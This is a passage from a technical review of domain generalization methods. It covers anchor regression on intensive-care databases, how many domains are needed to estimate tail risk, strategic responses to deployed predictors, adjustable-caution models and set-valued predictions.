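Studies of causal inputs compare full caution with none. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate levels of caution on records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They applied linear anchor regression, in which γ sets how large a shift to prepare for, and anchor boosting, their new version based on decision trees.

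The models predicted two blood measurements, creatinine and lactate, and two emergencies, kidney injury and circulatory failure. Londschien and colleagues trained them on six databases and also used each database to test models trained on the other five. Before the analysis, they set aside three further databases as "truly out-of-distribution". One covers hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records, one comes from a Chinese children's hospital, and one contains only Chinese patients with a suspected infection.

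For creatinine, anchor boosting lowered the mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear method lowered it by between 1% and 3% in three databases, two of which were among those set aside. For some databases and tasks, caution did not help. The gains were also measured at a good value of γ, which a developer would have to find without data from the new hospital. Cross-validation, which leaves out one training database at a time, usually gave a γ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this reasonable for the six similar databases but too low for the unusual ones.

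These gains are small compared with those in Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example. In that example, anchor regression with γ = 5 begins to beat least squares at a shift of t² = 2.2 and leads by 3% at t² = 2.6, while the causal slope does not beat least squares until t² = 4. The comparison is only a rough guide because nobody has fitted the example to hospital data, but one would expect gains of this size from shifts a little past the point where moderate caution breaks even.

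The percentage reduction in squared error can understate a model's practical value. Londschien and colleagues therefore asked how many patients from the new hospital were needed to train an equally good model from scratch. Fewer than 100 were enough for the children's hospital, which makes it the most shifted database by this measure. In several other databases, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the model without the penalty. Each additional patient tends to improve a model less than the one before, so even a 1% reduction in error can take many more patients to match.

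Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest in the most shifted databases. The children's hospital fits this conclusion well when gains are measured on the error scale. When they are measured in patients, however, its gain is relatively small, and one of the largest gains is in an ordinary American database. The tendency is plausible and agrees with the theory, but it is based on nine databases and depends on how the gains are measured.

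Anchor regression also changed the errors far less than they differed between databases. The theory assumes that every domain has the same amount of unavoidable noise, so that the most shifted domain has the highest error. In these data, some databases were harder to predict than others, and the ones with the highest errors were not always the most shifted. A developer who chose γ to minimize the highest error would therefore tune it to the noisiest database, which is the familiar argument for minimizing regret instead.

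### Checking with local patients

A hospital that can record outcomes for some of its own patients doesn't have to guess how large its shift is. Kostin and colleagues analyse this case for linear models. They use causal knowledge to list candidate predictors, each trained on outside data, and the hospital uses its own patients' data to choose among or combine them. If outside data are plentiful and the inputs don't differ too much, the number of local patients needed grows in inverse proportion to the difference in risk between the best candidate and the others. With fewer patients than that, no method can reliably do as well as the best candidate.

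In the three-variable example, the causal and least-squares predictors differ in risk by 0.44 at s = 3 and by 2.67 at s = 10. A hospital at s = 3 would therefore need about six times as many patients as one at s = 10 to tell which predictor is better, but it would also lose less by choosing wrongly. Kostin and colleagues prove that large shifts generally produce large differences in risk, so the hospitals where caution matters most can find out fastest which predictor is better. They can do so only if they can wait for outcomes before relying on the predictor.

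### From benchmark results to a criterion

Benchmark results can suggest, without establishing, that one predictor is better in every domain. If a predictor that uses all inputs does better on each of 16 tasks, a developer who ranks predictors by average risk has good reason to use it, because a rare failure would have to be very severe to reverse the average. A developer who uses the 90% quantile has weaker support, since the results cannot rule out failures in more than a tenth of domains. For a developer who uses the maximum risk, the results provide almost no evidence about domains outside the test.

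The results are more relevant to the choice of predictor than to the choice of criterion. Someone who cares only about performance at the worst hospital may still reject the causal predictor because its recorded causes are incomplete or their relation to the outcome is not fixed. Nastl and Hardt's findings on the drop in accuracy support this position by undermining the assumption that a short list of known causes gives a stable predictor. The minimax argument for the causal predictor depends on that assumption, however large the shifts are.

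A decisive test would need many domains for one task. If a predictor never does worse than the causal one in n independent test domains, then with 95% confidence it does worse in less than about 3/n of all domains. Showing that this share is below 5% takes 59 domains, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

The test would also have to measure the size of each shift separately from the predictors' errors, since some domains are harder than others. Londschien and colleagues' count of equivalent local patients is one possible measure. Plotting the difference in risk between a cautious and an ordinary predictor against the size of the shift would show how large a shift must be before the cautious predictor does better, and the share of domains with shifts that large would show how often it does. Reports would need to give high quantiles of risk and regret as well as averages, because a cautious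 predictor can do worse than an ordinary one in most domains and still prevent the worst failures.

Some of the domains should include the kind of damage that the minimax argument is about. Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting hospital deaths across a change of clinical information system, which may alter the records for the same patients.

Suitable data may already exist. The wildlife camera data have 48 test domains, but their inputs are pixels. The largest of the nine intensive care databases covers 207 American hospitals, but Londschien and colleagues treated it as a single domain. Splitting it by hospital would give an average of about 900 stays per domain, and doctors can sort its inputs into causes, effects and treatments.

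## Can training domains show how bad a new one may be?

The average and quantile criteria assume that future domains come from the same source as the training domains. The worst-case criterion instead requires someone to specify which shifts are possible. How well the training domains can support either assumption depends first on how many there are.

### How many domains it takes to see the tail

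If domains are drawn independently from a distribution Q, the probability that none of n domains is among the worst fraction p for a fixed predictor is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of including at least one domain from the worst 10% therefore requires 29 domains, and the same chance of including one from the worst 1% requires 299.

| Number of domains | Chance of at least one from the worst 10% | Chance of at least one from the worst 1% |
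|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 6 | 47% | 6% |
| 29 | 95% | 25% |
| 48 | 99% | 38% |
| 207 | over 99% | 88% |
| 299 | over 99% | 95% |

The DomainBed datasets that Eastwood and colleagues used have four or six domains, which leaves three or five for training, so a training set probably contains none of the worst tenth of domains. The 48 test cameras of iWildCam almost certainly include some from the worst tenth, but probably none from the worst 1%. The intensive care database, with 207 hospitals, would be more likely to include one from the worst 1%.

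The highest risk among 29 hospitals is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the 90% quantile, but it can be far above the quantile itself. In the network with log-normal noise, the least-squares predictor's 90% quantile is 1.82, while its highest risk among 29 hospitals is typically about 3.5. With 100 hospitals, a developer can instead use the fifth-highest risk, typically about 2.6, as the limit.

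A guarantee that holds only on average over possible samples of domains needs fewer domains. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that domains are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If nine old hospitals and one new one are exchangeable, the new one has the highest risk of the ten with probability at most 1/10. Nine hospitals are therefore enough for a guarantee at the 90% level, and 99 are enough for the 99% level. By contrast, 29 hospitals give 95% confidence that the 90% level holds for the particular hospitals sampled.

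Duchi and colleagues use this idea to put margins of error around predictions. One of their methods trains a predictor on some of the domains, finds the margin that covers, say, 90% of the examples in each remaining domain, and applies one of the largest of these margins to the new domain. With four held-out domains, no such method can guarantee more than an 80% chance that the margin is wide enough for the new domain. In tests on chemical sensors and species data, the margins were often wider than necessary, and using a little information from the new domain narrowed them.

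These counts apply to a predictor chosen beforehand. A developer who also uses the hospitals to choose the predictor may pick one that happens to suit them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, analyse this problem. They fix a tolerable error and assume that some available predictor stays below it, with a margin to spare, in every domain. The developer draws n domains at random and takes the predictor whose highest error on them is lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of domains where this predictor exceeds the tolerable error is then at most a constant times

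**(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.**

The domain shattering dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of domains that the available predictors can split in every possible way. This means that for each subset, some predictor has an error clearly below the tolerable level on the domains in that subset and above it on the rest. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, for a slightly larger family of domains, no method can do much better than this bound.

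In the three-variable example, d is at most 1 because no predictor's risk falls as s rises, so none can do well in a noisy hospital and badly in a quieter one. Here 29 hospitals are enough even for choosing the predictor. The minimax weight for the noisiest of the 29 keeps the risk below 2 in every hospital that is no noisier, and with 95% probability that includes at least nine in ten hospitals. Now suppose there are k laboratory readings, each of which fails badly at a different hospital. A predictor can rely on any subset of the readings, so d is at least k. The number of hospitals needed grows roughly in proportion to d, so a predictor with many inputs that can fail separately may need several times 29 hospitals.

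Each domain must also be large enough for its risk to be measurable. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds that the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains grows, but never below a fixed minimum. The causal predictor illustrates why a minimum is plausible. Its true risk is 2.00 in every hospital, but if the noise is normal and each hospital supplies four patients, 1% of the measured risks will exceed 6.6 by chance, however many hospitals take part. With 100 patients per hospital, that threshold drops to 2.7. For the same reason, MolPCBA's 43,793 tiny test domains are less informative about the tail than their number suggests.

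### The assumed shape of the tail

When the training domains include little or nothing from the tail, any estimate of the tail depends on an assumption about its shape. Suppose a developer in the log-normal network knows the mean and standard deviation of s exactly (1.65 and 2.16) and fits a normal distribution to the risks, as the simpler version of EQRM does. Because the risk is linear in s, this is equivalent to assuming that s is normal.

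| Level α | s at that level, normal fit | True s | Weight b, normal fit | Weight b, true distribution | Hospitals above the predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.312 | 0.357 | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 0.231 | 0.163 | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 8.3 | 22.0 | 0.194 | 0.083 | 1.7% |

The normal fit is too cautious at α = 0.9 and not cautious enough at the higher levels. A developer who asks for 0.99 gets the predictor that is optimal at 0.971, and one who asks for 0.999 gets the predictor that is optimal at 0.983. The level α therefore reflects both a tolerance for failure and an assumption about the tail.

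The error affects the promised risk more than the quality of the predictor. At α = 0.99, the developer would promise a risk of at most 1.54 in 99% of hospitals, but nearly three times as many hospitals as expected would exceed it. The predictor's true 99% quantile is 1.73, only slightly above the lowest possible value of 1.67. At α = 0.999, the predictor's true quantile is 2.12, and the causal predictor would have been better by the developer's own criterion.

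More careful statistics cannot always correct the error. A second network might differ from the first only in its noisiest 5% of hospitals, which are ten times noisier. With ten training hospitals, there is a 60% chance that none comes from that 5%. The data are then the same for both networks, although the right weight at α = 0.99 is 0.163 in one and 0.019 in the other. An engineer who knew that several sources of error multiply in these instruments would have a reason to fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of s. That would give the right answer in the first network, but it relies on the kind of knowledge about shifts that the quantile criterion was meant to make unnecessary.

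### Walley's objection

Singh and colleagues take a more basic objection from the statistician Peter Walley, who wrote in 1991 about probabilities as dispositions to act, such as accepting certain bets. If someone gives probability 0.9 to one distribution of patients and 0.1 to another, then to bet consistently on the next patient they must act as if the patient came from a single distribution, the mixture of the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that assuming a distribution over domains is equivalent to assuming identically distributed data.

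The objection is largely correct for the average criterion. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor's average error over domains equals its error on one large domain that mixes them all. A developer who cares only about the average can therefore ignore which hospital a patient will come from, although grouping patients by hospital may still help in training.

The quantile criterion does not reduce to the mixture in this way. In network A, every hospital uses a precise instrument with noise variance 1 for 90% of its patients and a poor one with variance 10 for the rest. In network B, 90% of hospitals use only the precise instrument and 10% use only the poor one. The pooled patients have the same distribution in both networks. The least-squares predictor's risk is 1.07 in every hospital of network A, but in network B it is 0.67 in 90% of hospitals and 4.67 in the other 10%, so the quantile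 risk at level 0.95 is 1.07 in A and 4.67 in B. A distribution over domains therefore contains information that the mixture loses, and assuming that one exists is weaker than assuming that all patients are independent draws from one distribution.

The objection still applies at the level of domains, because the next hospital must come from the same source as the training hospitals. Singh and colleagues describe an engineer who has data from European hospitals but does not know whether doctors will use the product in Europe or elsewhere. Data from more European hospitals would not reduce this uncertainty. Eastwood and colleagues concede that domains are rarely independent and identically distributed in practice, since hospitals share funders and service providers.

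### Sampling hospitals at random

Eastwood and colleagues reply that developers can bring the assumption closer to true by changing how they collect data. They propose selecting 100 American hospitals at random, labeling data from them, training at the desired α, and deploying the system in all American hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about α.

When the developer selects hospitals at random from a fixed list, the probability comes from the selection procedure, so nobody has to believe in a natural law that generates hospitals. Shared funders aren't a problem either, because a random sample represents the list however closely its hospitals are connected. Walley's argument about betting is much weaker against a probability that the developer creates with a lottery.

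One hundred hospitals are enough to assess the worst tenth, but there is a 37% chance that they include none from the worst 1%. The developer should also keep some hospitals out of training. If 71 are used for training and 29 for checking, the developer can be 95% confident that the risk in at least 90% of the hospitals on the list is no higher than the highest risk among the 29.

Refusals are another problem. If hospitals in the worst tenth are half as likely to take part as the others, it takes 56 participating hospitals instead of 29 for a 95% chance of including one from the worst tenth. If all of the worst tenth refuse, no number is enough. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is expensive, slow and vulnerable to new hospitals. It also provides no evidence about hospitals in other countries, or about the same hospitals after they replace their equipment.

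They defend the plan by arguing that its rivals rely on assumptions about the type of shift that are "impossible to test". This is slightly too strong, because one hospital with s = 12 would refute an engineer's claim that s never exceeds 10. But data can't confirm the claim. If none of 29 randomly chosen hospitals exceeds the limit, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of hospitals do, and a minimax guarantee requires that none does. Support for the limit has to come from outside the training data, for example from the physics of the instrument. A hospital network could also enforce the limit by rejecting any instrument that fails a precision check, though this would not catch mixed-up samples or reversed readings.

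### Shifts that respond to the predictor

Random sampling works only if hospitals behave the same way after deployment as before. Kühne and colleagues study cases where they do not, which they call prediction-intervention games. A leader publishes a predictor f. A follower examines it and then chooses, from a set of permitted interventions on the inputs, the one that best serves the follower's own objective. The leader knows which inputs the follower can change but may not know what the follower wants. The leader's problem is to

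**minimize R(f, e\*(f)), where e\*(f) is the domain that the follower creates in response to f.**

If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader counts the worst of them.

One example is a car insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour, both of which are correlated with claims. A customer can request quotes on a website and then choose the car with the lowest premium. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the chance of an accident, but choosing another colour lowers only the premium.

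American credit scoring provides a real case. Scores have traditionally counted credit card accounts on which a person is only an authorized user, partly because lenders must consider accounts that spouses share. Some companies charge applicants $1,000 to $2,000 to add them to a stranger's old, well-kept account, which improves their record without changing how they repay. Brevoort, Avery and Canner, whom Kühne and colleagues cite, estimated that one such account would lift 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that it would exclude authorized-user accounts, but it reduced their weight instead after warnings that exclusion might be illegal. Excluding them would not have significantly changed overall accuracy, but it would have made scores less accurate for people with few accounts of their own.

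Past frequencies are misleading in such cases because the size of the shift depends on the predictor. Suppose that every hospital in the three-variable example has s = 1, and that an insurer begins to pay hospitals according to predicted severity. A hospital that adds c to every reading raises its predictions by bc. If this costs the hospital c²/6 in the same units, its best choice is c = 3b. Before deployment, the least-squares predictor has risk 0.67 in every hospital, so every quantile estimated from a sample of a thousand hospitals would be 0.67. After deployment, every hospital adds 2 to its readings, which raises the risk to 2.44 in all of them.

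Reducing the weight makes the predictor rely less on the reading and gives hospitals less reason to alter it. The extra risk is b²c² = 9b⁴, so halving the weight from 2/3 to 1/3 cuts the extra risk from 1.78 to 0.11, and the total risk is 1.11. The causal predictor still has risk 2.00, since hospitals gain nothing by altering a reading that it ignores.

Research on performative prediction, which studies how deployed models change the data they later receive, often relies on retraining. In this example, one round of retraining would be enough, because least squares with an intercept would learn to subtract the added 2. But the leader in a prediction-intervention game has to commit before seeing any response, as a developer does when a hospital buys a finished product.

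Without data on the response, the leader can use the worst case as a limit. Whatever the follower wants, the leader's risk cannot exceed the highest risk over all permitted interventions. This limit can be much too pessimistic when the follower is not trying to cause errors. In this example, hospitals that want higher payments have no reason to replace their readings with random numbers, so a predictor with b = 1/3 does better than the causal one.

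Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket, which consists of the causes of Y and any other inputs that are informative and safe from interference, minimizes the worst-case risk under either of two conditions. The first is that for every permitted domain there is another permitted domain in which the blanket's inputs have the same distribution and the inputs open to interference add no information about Y. The second is that the follower can turn every direct effect of Y within its reach into pure noise, and that any other direct effect of Y that they influence is also within its reach. In the hospital example the reading is the only effect, so the second condition holds if hospitals can report random numbers, and the blanket then contains only the cause.

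They also compare the blanket with the causal predictor in the game itself. The blanket is never worse in a fixed domain, but it could still do worse in the game because the follower may respond differently to the two predictors. They prove that the blanket does at least as well against a follower who wants to maximize the leader's risk, and against one who wants higher or lower predictions and whose cost does not depend on the predictor. The second result holds because both predictors' average prediction equals the average outcome in every domain, so the follower has the same preferences under either predictor and creates the same domain.

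With other objectives the order can reverse. In one constructed example with two domains, the causal predictor's squared errors are 0.25 in the first domain and 0.22 in the second, and the blanket's are 0.25 and 0. The follower minimizes the average squared prediction, so it chooses the second domain under the causal predictor and the first under the blanket. The leader's error is therefore 0.22 with the causal predictor and 0.25 with the blanket.

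In the light tunnel experiment, the opponent wanted to lower the average prediction, not to cause errors. It could lower the average substantially only when the predictor used every input. These guarantees concern ideal predictors, but a developer has to fit one to data. In simulations with a nonlinear model, the opponent could move inputs to values where the fitted predictor was inaccurate, even when the predictor used only the causes or the stable blanket. The errors of these two predictors became more stable as the training sample grew, but the predictor that used every input remained vulnerable.

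## What is at stake, and who chooses the criterion

A developer who knew exactly how each predictor's risk varies across hospitals would still have to choose a criterion. In the network with log-normal noise, the quantile predictor for α = 0.9 has a higher mean risk than the average-case predictor but a lower risk in the noisiest fifth of hospitals. The choice between them depends on how much harm a high risk does and to whom.

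### Four cases

An insurer that pays for errors in 100 hospitals cares about the total across all of them. In a single hospital drawn from the network, the average-case predictor has a higher risk than the quantile predictor with probability 19%. Over 100 hospitals, it has the higher total less than 1% of the time, because the quiet hospitals offset the noisy ones. The insurer is therefore almost certain to benefit from its lower mean. A hospital that buys the product for itself gets only one draw, and no other hospital will make up for a bad result. It may still prefer the lower mean if harm is proportional to risk.

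Harm is roughly proportional to risk when an error leads to a repeated blood test, but not when risk above some level causes irreversible damage at a hospital. In the network of ten hospitals, nine with s = 1 and one with s = 10, the lowest possible average risk is 0.974, and the noisy hospital then has a risk of 3.10. Capping that hospital's risk at 3 raises the average only to 0.975. Capping it at 2 raises the average to 1.10, and capping it at 1.67, the lowest risk possible there, raises the average to 1.44. A developer who can say where irreversible harm begins may therefore need much less caution than minimax training provides.

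Ownership matters because lowering the average risk can help patients at some hospitals while harming patients at others. In the same network, replacing the causal predictor with least squares lowers the risk by 1.33 in each of nine hospitals and raises it by 2.67 in the tenth. For a single owner responsible for all ten, this is a large net reduction in risk. If the hospitals are separate, patients at the tenth face a higher risk and only patients elsewhere benefit. Switching from the causal predictor to b = 1/3 leaves the risk at the noisy tenth hospital at 2.00 and lowers it from 2.00 to 1.00 at the other nine, so nobody has a reason to object. But if the hospitals already use least squares, nine of them would object to b = 1/3, because it raises their risk from 0.67 to 1.00.

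The choice matters less if the hospital can update the model. Suppose each hospital retrains after a month and then reaches its lowest possible risk. Starting with least squares instead of the causal predictor raises the noisy hospital's risk by 2.67 for one month, or 0.22 averaged over a year. Starting with the causal predictor raises a quiet hospital's risk by 1.33 for one month, or 0.11 over a year. Updating shrinks both increases by the same factor, so it doesn't favour either predictor unless the harm in the first month is irreversible. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' repeated game, one more domain after t domains adds regret of order 1/t, and ERM attains this rate. They consider the approach especially suitable for gradual shifts.

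### One model for every attitude to risk

The people who know these facts are often not the people who train the model. Singh and colleagues describe an engineer who builds medical software and a doctor who uses it. Consulting every doctor in advance may be slow or impossible, and a model built for one doctor's attitude to risk may not suit another, so the engineer usually guesses. Singh and colleagues propose imprecise domain generalization, in which the engineer trains one model for a range of criteria and the doctor picks a criterion when using it.

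The criteria are the superquantiles of the training risks at every level λ, from the average risk at λ = 0 to the risk on the worst training domain at λ = 1. Singh and colleagues considered letting users weight the domains directly, but decided against it because such weights are hard to interpret and a user might unknowingly favour the domains that are easiest to predict.

The augmented predictor takes the level as an extra input:

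**h(x, λ) = the prediction for a case with inputs x at level λ.**

In the log-normal network, the ideal augmented predictor is (1 − b(λ))X1 + b(λ)X2, where the weight b(λ) falls from 0.548 at λ = 0 to 0.238 at λ = 0.9 and 0.116 at λ = 0.99. A doctor who becomes more worried about noisy readings can raise λ without retraining. In a neural network, extra layers or a second, smaller network use λ to adjust the main network's calculations.

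### A training rule that favours no level

The obvious way to train such a model is to draw levels from a distribution and minimize the average of their superquantile risks. If the model is flexible enough to contain the best predictor for every level, training with any distribution that gives all levels positive probability will find them all. A less flexible model may have to do worse at one level to do better at another, and the trade-off then depends on the distribution. Singh and colleagues argue that even a uniform distribution expresses a judgement about users, when the engineer doesn't know what they want.

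Their rule therefore chooses a new distribution at every step. It calculates the gradient of the risk at each level, finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and only two levels matter, with gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Equal weights give the average (1.5, 1), and a step against it increases the risk at the second level. The shortest weighted average is (0, 1), with weights 0.2 and 0.8. A small step against this vector lowers both risks at the same rate. Singh and colleagues prove that, in general, a small enough step of this kind worsens no level and improves at least one. When the shortest average is zero, no small change can improve every level at once, and training stops.

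The theorem assumes exact gradients and a free choice among all distributions. The working algorithm estimates the gradients from a sample of levels and searches only the two-parameter family of beta distributions, so a step may worsen some levels slightly.

A second result limits how much a user loses because the engineer did not know the user's level. Suppose that there are n examples per training domain, that training uses m sampled levels, and that no loss exceeds M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the user's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk at that level by at most

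**2M × [√(L/(2n)) + √(L/(2m(1 − q)(1 − qᵐ)))],**

where L = log(6(1 − qᵐ)/(δ − qᵐ)) and δ must be larger than qᵐ. The number q lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 when training seldom samples levels near the user's. At q = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 9,600 sampled levels to bring the second term down to a tenth of M.

The bound supports the method less than it appears to. It requires the criterion to be a linear function of the domains' risks. The average meets this requirement, but the superquantile at a higher level does not, because the domains that count as worst change with the predictor. The bound also lacks a term for the model's flexibility, which such bounds normally need. It applies only to risks in the training domains, not to risks in new ones.

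### Tests of the adjustable model

For each level a user might choose, Singh and colleagues measured how much a model's superquantile risk exceeded that of a model trained for that level. They then took the largest excess over all levels. This is regret over users' preferences, whereas the minimax regret in earlier sections was over domains.

In their first simulation, with 250 training domains and 250 test domains, the largest regret was 0.87 for the adjustable model, compared with 6.18 for average-case training and 2.01 for worst-case training. A second comparison used only adjustable models. The largest regret was 0.56 with the new training rule and 0.94 with levels drawn uniformly, although uniform sampling did better for very cautious users.

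These differences are hard to reconcile with the published description of the simulation. In each domain, the outcome is a slope times the input plus noise, and the slope is equally likely to lie between 1 and 1.1 or between −1.1 and −1. Under squared error, this symmetry makes a prediction of zero nearly optimal at every level, so the level the user chooses should hardly matter. The actual split between positive and negative slopes may have been uneven.

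The bike-rental data are therefore the better evidence. The task is to predict hourly rentals from the weather. The domains are the four seasons of each of two years, with the first year used for training and the second for testing. The largest regret was 0.42 for the adjustable model, 4.81 for average-case training, 0.66 for worst-case training and 0.72 for uniform sampling of levels. An engineer who had to ship a fixed model without knowing the user would thus have done far better to train for the worst case than for the average. At high levels, the adjustable model even beat models trained for exactly those levels. According to Singh and colleagues, this is because a superquantile at a high level discards the data from easier domains, while the adjustable model also learns from neighbouring levels. The evidence is still limited, since there were only four test domains.

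They also changed Colored MNIST so that colour predicts the digit's class in one direction in seven of ten training domains, and in the opposite direction or hardly at all in the other three. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The last column gives the largest shortfall in accuracy, across eleven test domains, relative to a classifier trained for that domain.

| Method | Colour as in most training domains | Colour uninformative | Colour reversed | Largest shortfall |
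|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 72.7 |
| EQRM | 67.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 32.2 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 31.5 |
| Adjustable model | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 29.7 |

The adjustable model does well in every column because the user sets a low level for the familiar domains and a high one for the others. The fixed models' results did not benefit from knowing which domains were familiar. A user with that knowledge who switched between the ERM and EQRM models would have had a largest shortfall of 27.9. The adjustable model's advantage over switching is that it needs only one network and also offers the levels in between.

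### What a level can and cannot express

In the Colored MNIST test, the user raises the level because the next domain is likely to be unusual, which is a belief and not an attitude to risk. A hospital that knows its readings have s = 10 should use b = 0.167 even if it is indifferent to risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates belief from attitude to risk with a two-parameter rule. One parameter sets how many probability distributions count as plausible given the data, and the other sets how much weight the worst outcomes get. Expected risk, the superquantile, the worst expected loss over a set of distributions and Wald's minimax rule are all special cases. The rule applies to the outcomes of individual predictions, but a hospital network could make the same distinction for domains.

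Singh and colleagues admit that users may not know their own level. Users may give a range when asked, and it is unclear how to translate a doctor's idea of safe performance into a number between 0 and 1. Showing them the consequences would probably help. Few doctors could choose between levels 0 and 0.9 in the abstract, but more could say whether they would accept a mean risk of 1.26 instead of 0.90 to lower the average risk in the noisiest tenth of hospitals from 2.34 to 1.52.

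Training also takes more computation, in proportion to the number of levels sampled at each step. No setting of the level protects against shifts beyond the training domains. On the standard Colored MNIST, where colour is misleading in the same direction in both training domains, the adjustable model reached only 28.4% accuracy, about the same as ERM. Adding V-REx's variance penalty raised this to 71.4%.

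Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to harmful answers from language models in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Their level is the share of answers to a prompt, counted from the worst, that training should improve, and they argue that no single level is likely to suit both medical advice and creative writing. One adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. Building the level into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than stating the level in the prompt. Training draws levels from a fixed distribution, so the builder still influences which users the model serves best.

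### Answering with a set

When domains disagree, a predictor can also return an interval or a set of labels, which is less precise but likely to contain the truth in every domain. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims for this when no one is allowed to reveal which source a patient came from, and warns that margins calibrated on pooled data are valid only for the mixture of sources.

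In the ten-hospital network, if the noise is normal, the least-squares prediction plus or minus 1.55 contains the true severity for 90% of all patients, but for 94% in the quiet hospitals and 53% in the noisy one. Covering 90% of patients in the noisy hospital as well requires a margin of 3.55 with least squares, 2.33 with the causal predictor and 2.12 with the minimax-risk predictor (b = 0.167). So if the margin is the same for every patient, the minimax-risk predictor gives the narrowest interval, and requiring coverage in every hospital selects the same predictor as minimizing worst-case risk. Prediction sets add something new when they can be wider for ambiguous patients, such as those whose exposure and laboratory reading disagree, and narrower for the rest.

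Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, develop this approach for classification. For each label, they measure recall, the share of cases with that label whose set includes it. A domain counts as a success if recall reaches a target, such as 90%, for every label. The goal is to

**minimize the share of domains that miss the target, while keeping the sets small.**

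Quantile risk minimization fixes the share of domains to protect and minimizes the risk, while this criterion fixes the tolerable error and minimizes the share of failures. The second condition is necessary because a predictor that always returns every label has perfect recall but is useless.

Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that success in the training domains can carry over to new ones. They assume that, within each domain, the inputs for each label are normally distributed, and that the shape of this distribution is the same in all domains except for its centre and scale. Take K labels and d inputs, and suppose the number of training domains is at least a constant times

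**K²(d + log(K/δ)) / ε².**

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every linear predictor that meets the target in all training domains misses it in at most a fraction ε of new domains. With two labels, ten inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,500 domains before multiplying by the unspecified constant. Without restrictions on the domains, no such guarantee is possible for linear predictors with two or more inputs, because one can construct a collection of any number of domains such that, for each subset, some linear predictor succeeds on that subset and fails on the rest.

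Their training method, SET-COVER, gives each combination of domain and label its own weight. The loss penalizes including wrong labels in the predicted set and omitting correct ones, with the omissions weighted by combination. The method periodically raises the weights of combinations whose recall is below the target and lowers the others. A simpler alternative, robust conformal prediction, trains one ordinary classifier and finds, for each training domain, the score threshold that gives 90% recall. It then includes a label if its score exceeds any of these thresholds.

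The table shows the share of unseen domains that met the 90% target and the average number of labels per set in a typical domain. Camelyon contains tissue images that may show a tumour, and each patient is a domain. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years.

| Dataset | Possible labels | ERM: met target | Robust conformal: met target | Set size | SET-COVER: met target | Set size |
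|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 2 | 63% | 93% | 1.79 | 71% | 1.05 |
| FMoW | 3 | 8% | 43% | 1.17 | 72% | 1.10 |
| iWildCam | 3 | 71% | 86% | 2.00 | 82% | 1.01 |

On FMoW, SET-COVER gained 64 percentage points over ERM by adding a second label to about one image in ten. In a separate run, no single-answer method, including V-REx and CORAL, met the target in more than 20% of the FMoW domains. On Camelyon, SET-COVER's advantage over ERM was within the variation between training runs. Robust conformal prediction protected far more patients there, but it returned both "tumour" and "no tumour" for roughly four images in five. Neither method met the target in every new domain, which is unsurprising with so few training domains (20 on Camelyon and FMoW, 80 on iWildCam).

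SET-COVER took about 30% longer to train than ERM. It also requires a value judgment from practitioners, whom Tsibulsky and colleagues expect to set the recall target. On FMoW, raising the target from 80% to 95% increased the typical set size from 1.01 to 1.22 and reduced the share of domains that met the target from 94% to 53%. On Amazon reviews, where the task is to predict a one-to-five-star rating, SET-COVER met an 80% target for 98% of unseen reviewers, but its typical set contained 2.7 of the five ratings. How much a larger set matters depends on how it is used. A pathologist can take a second look at an image with two labels, but a system that must automatically admit or discharge a patient still needs a rule for choosing when the set contains both options.
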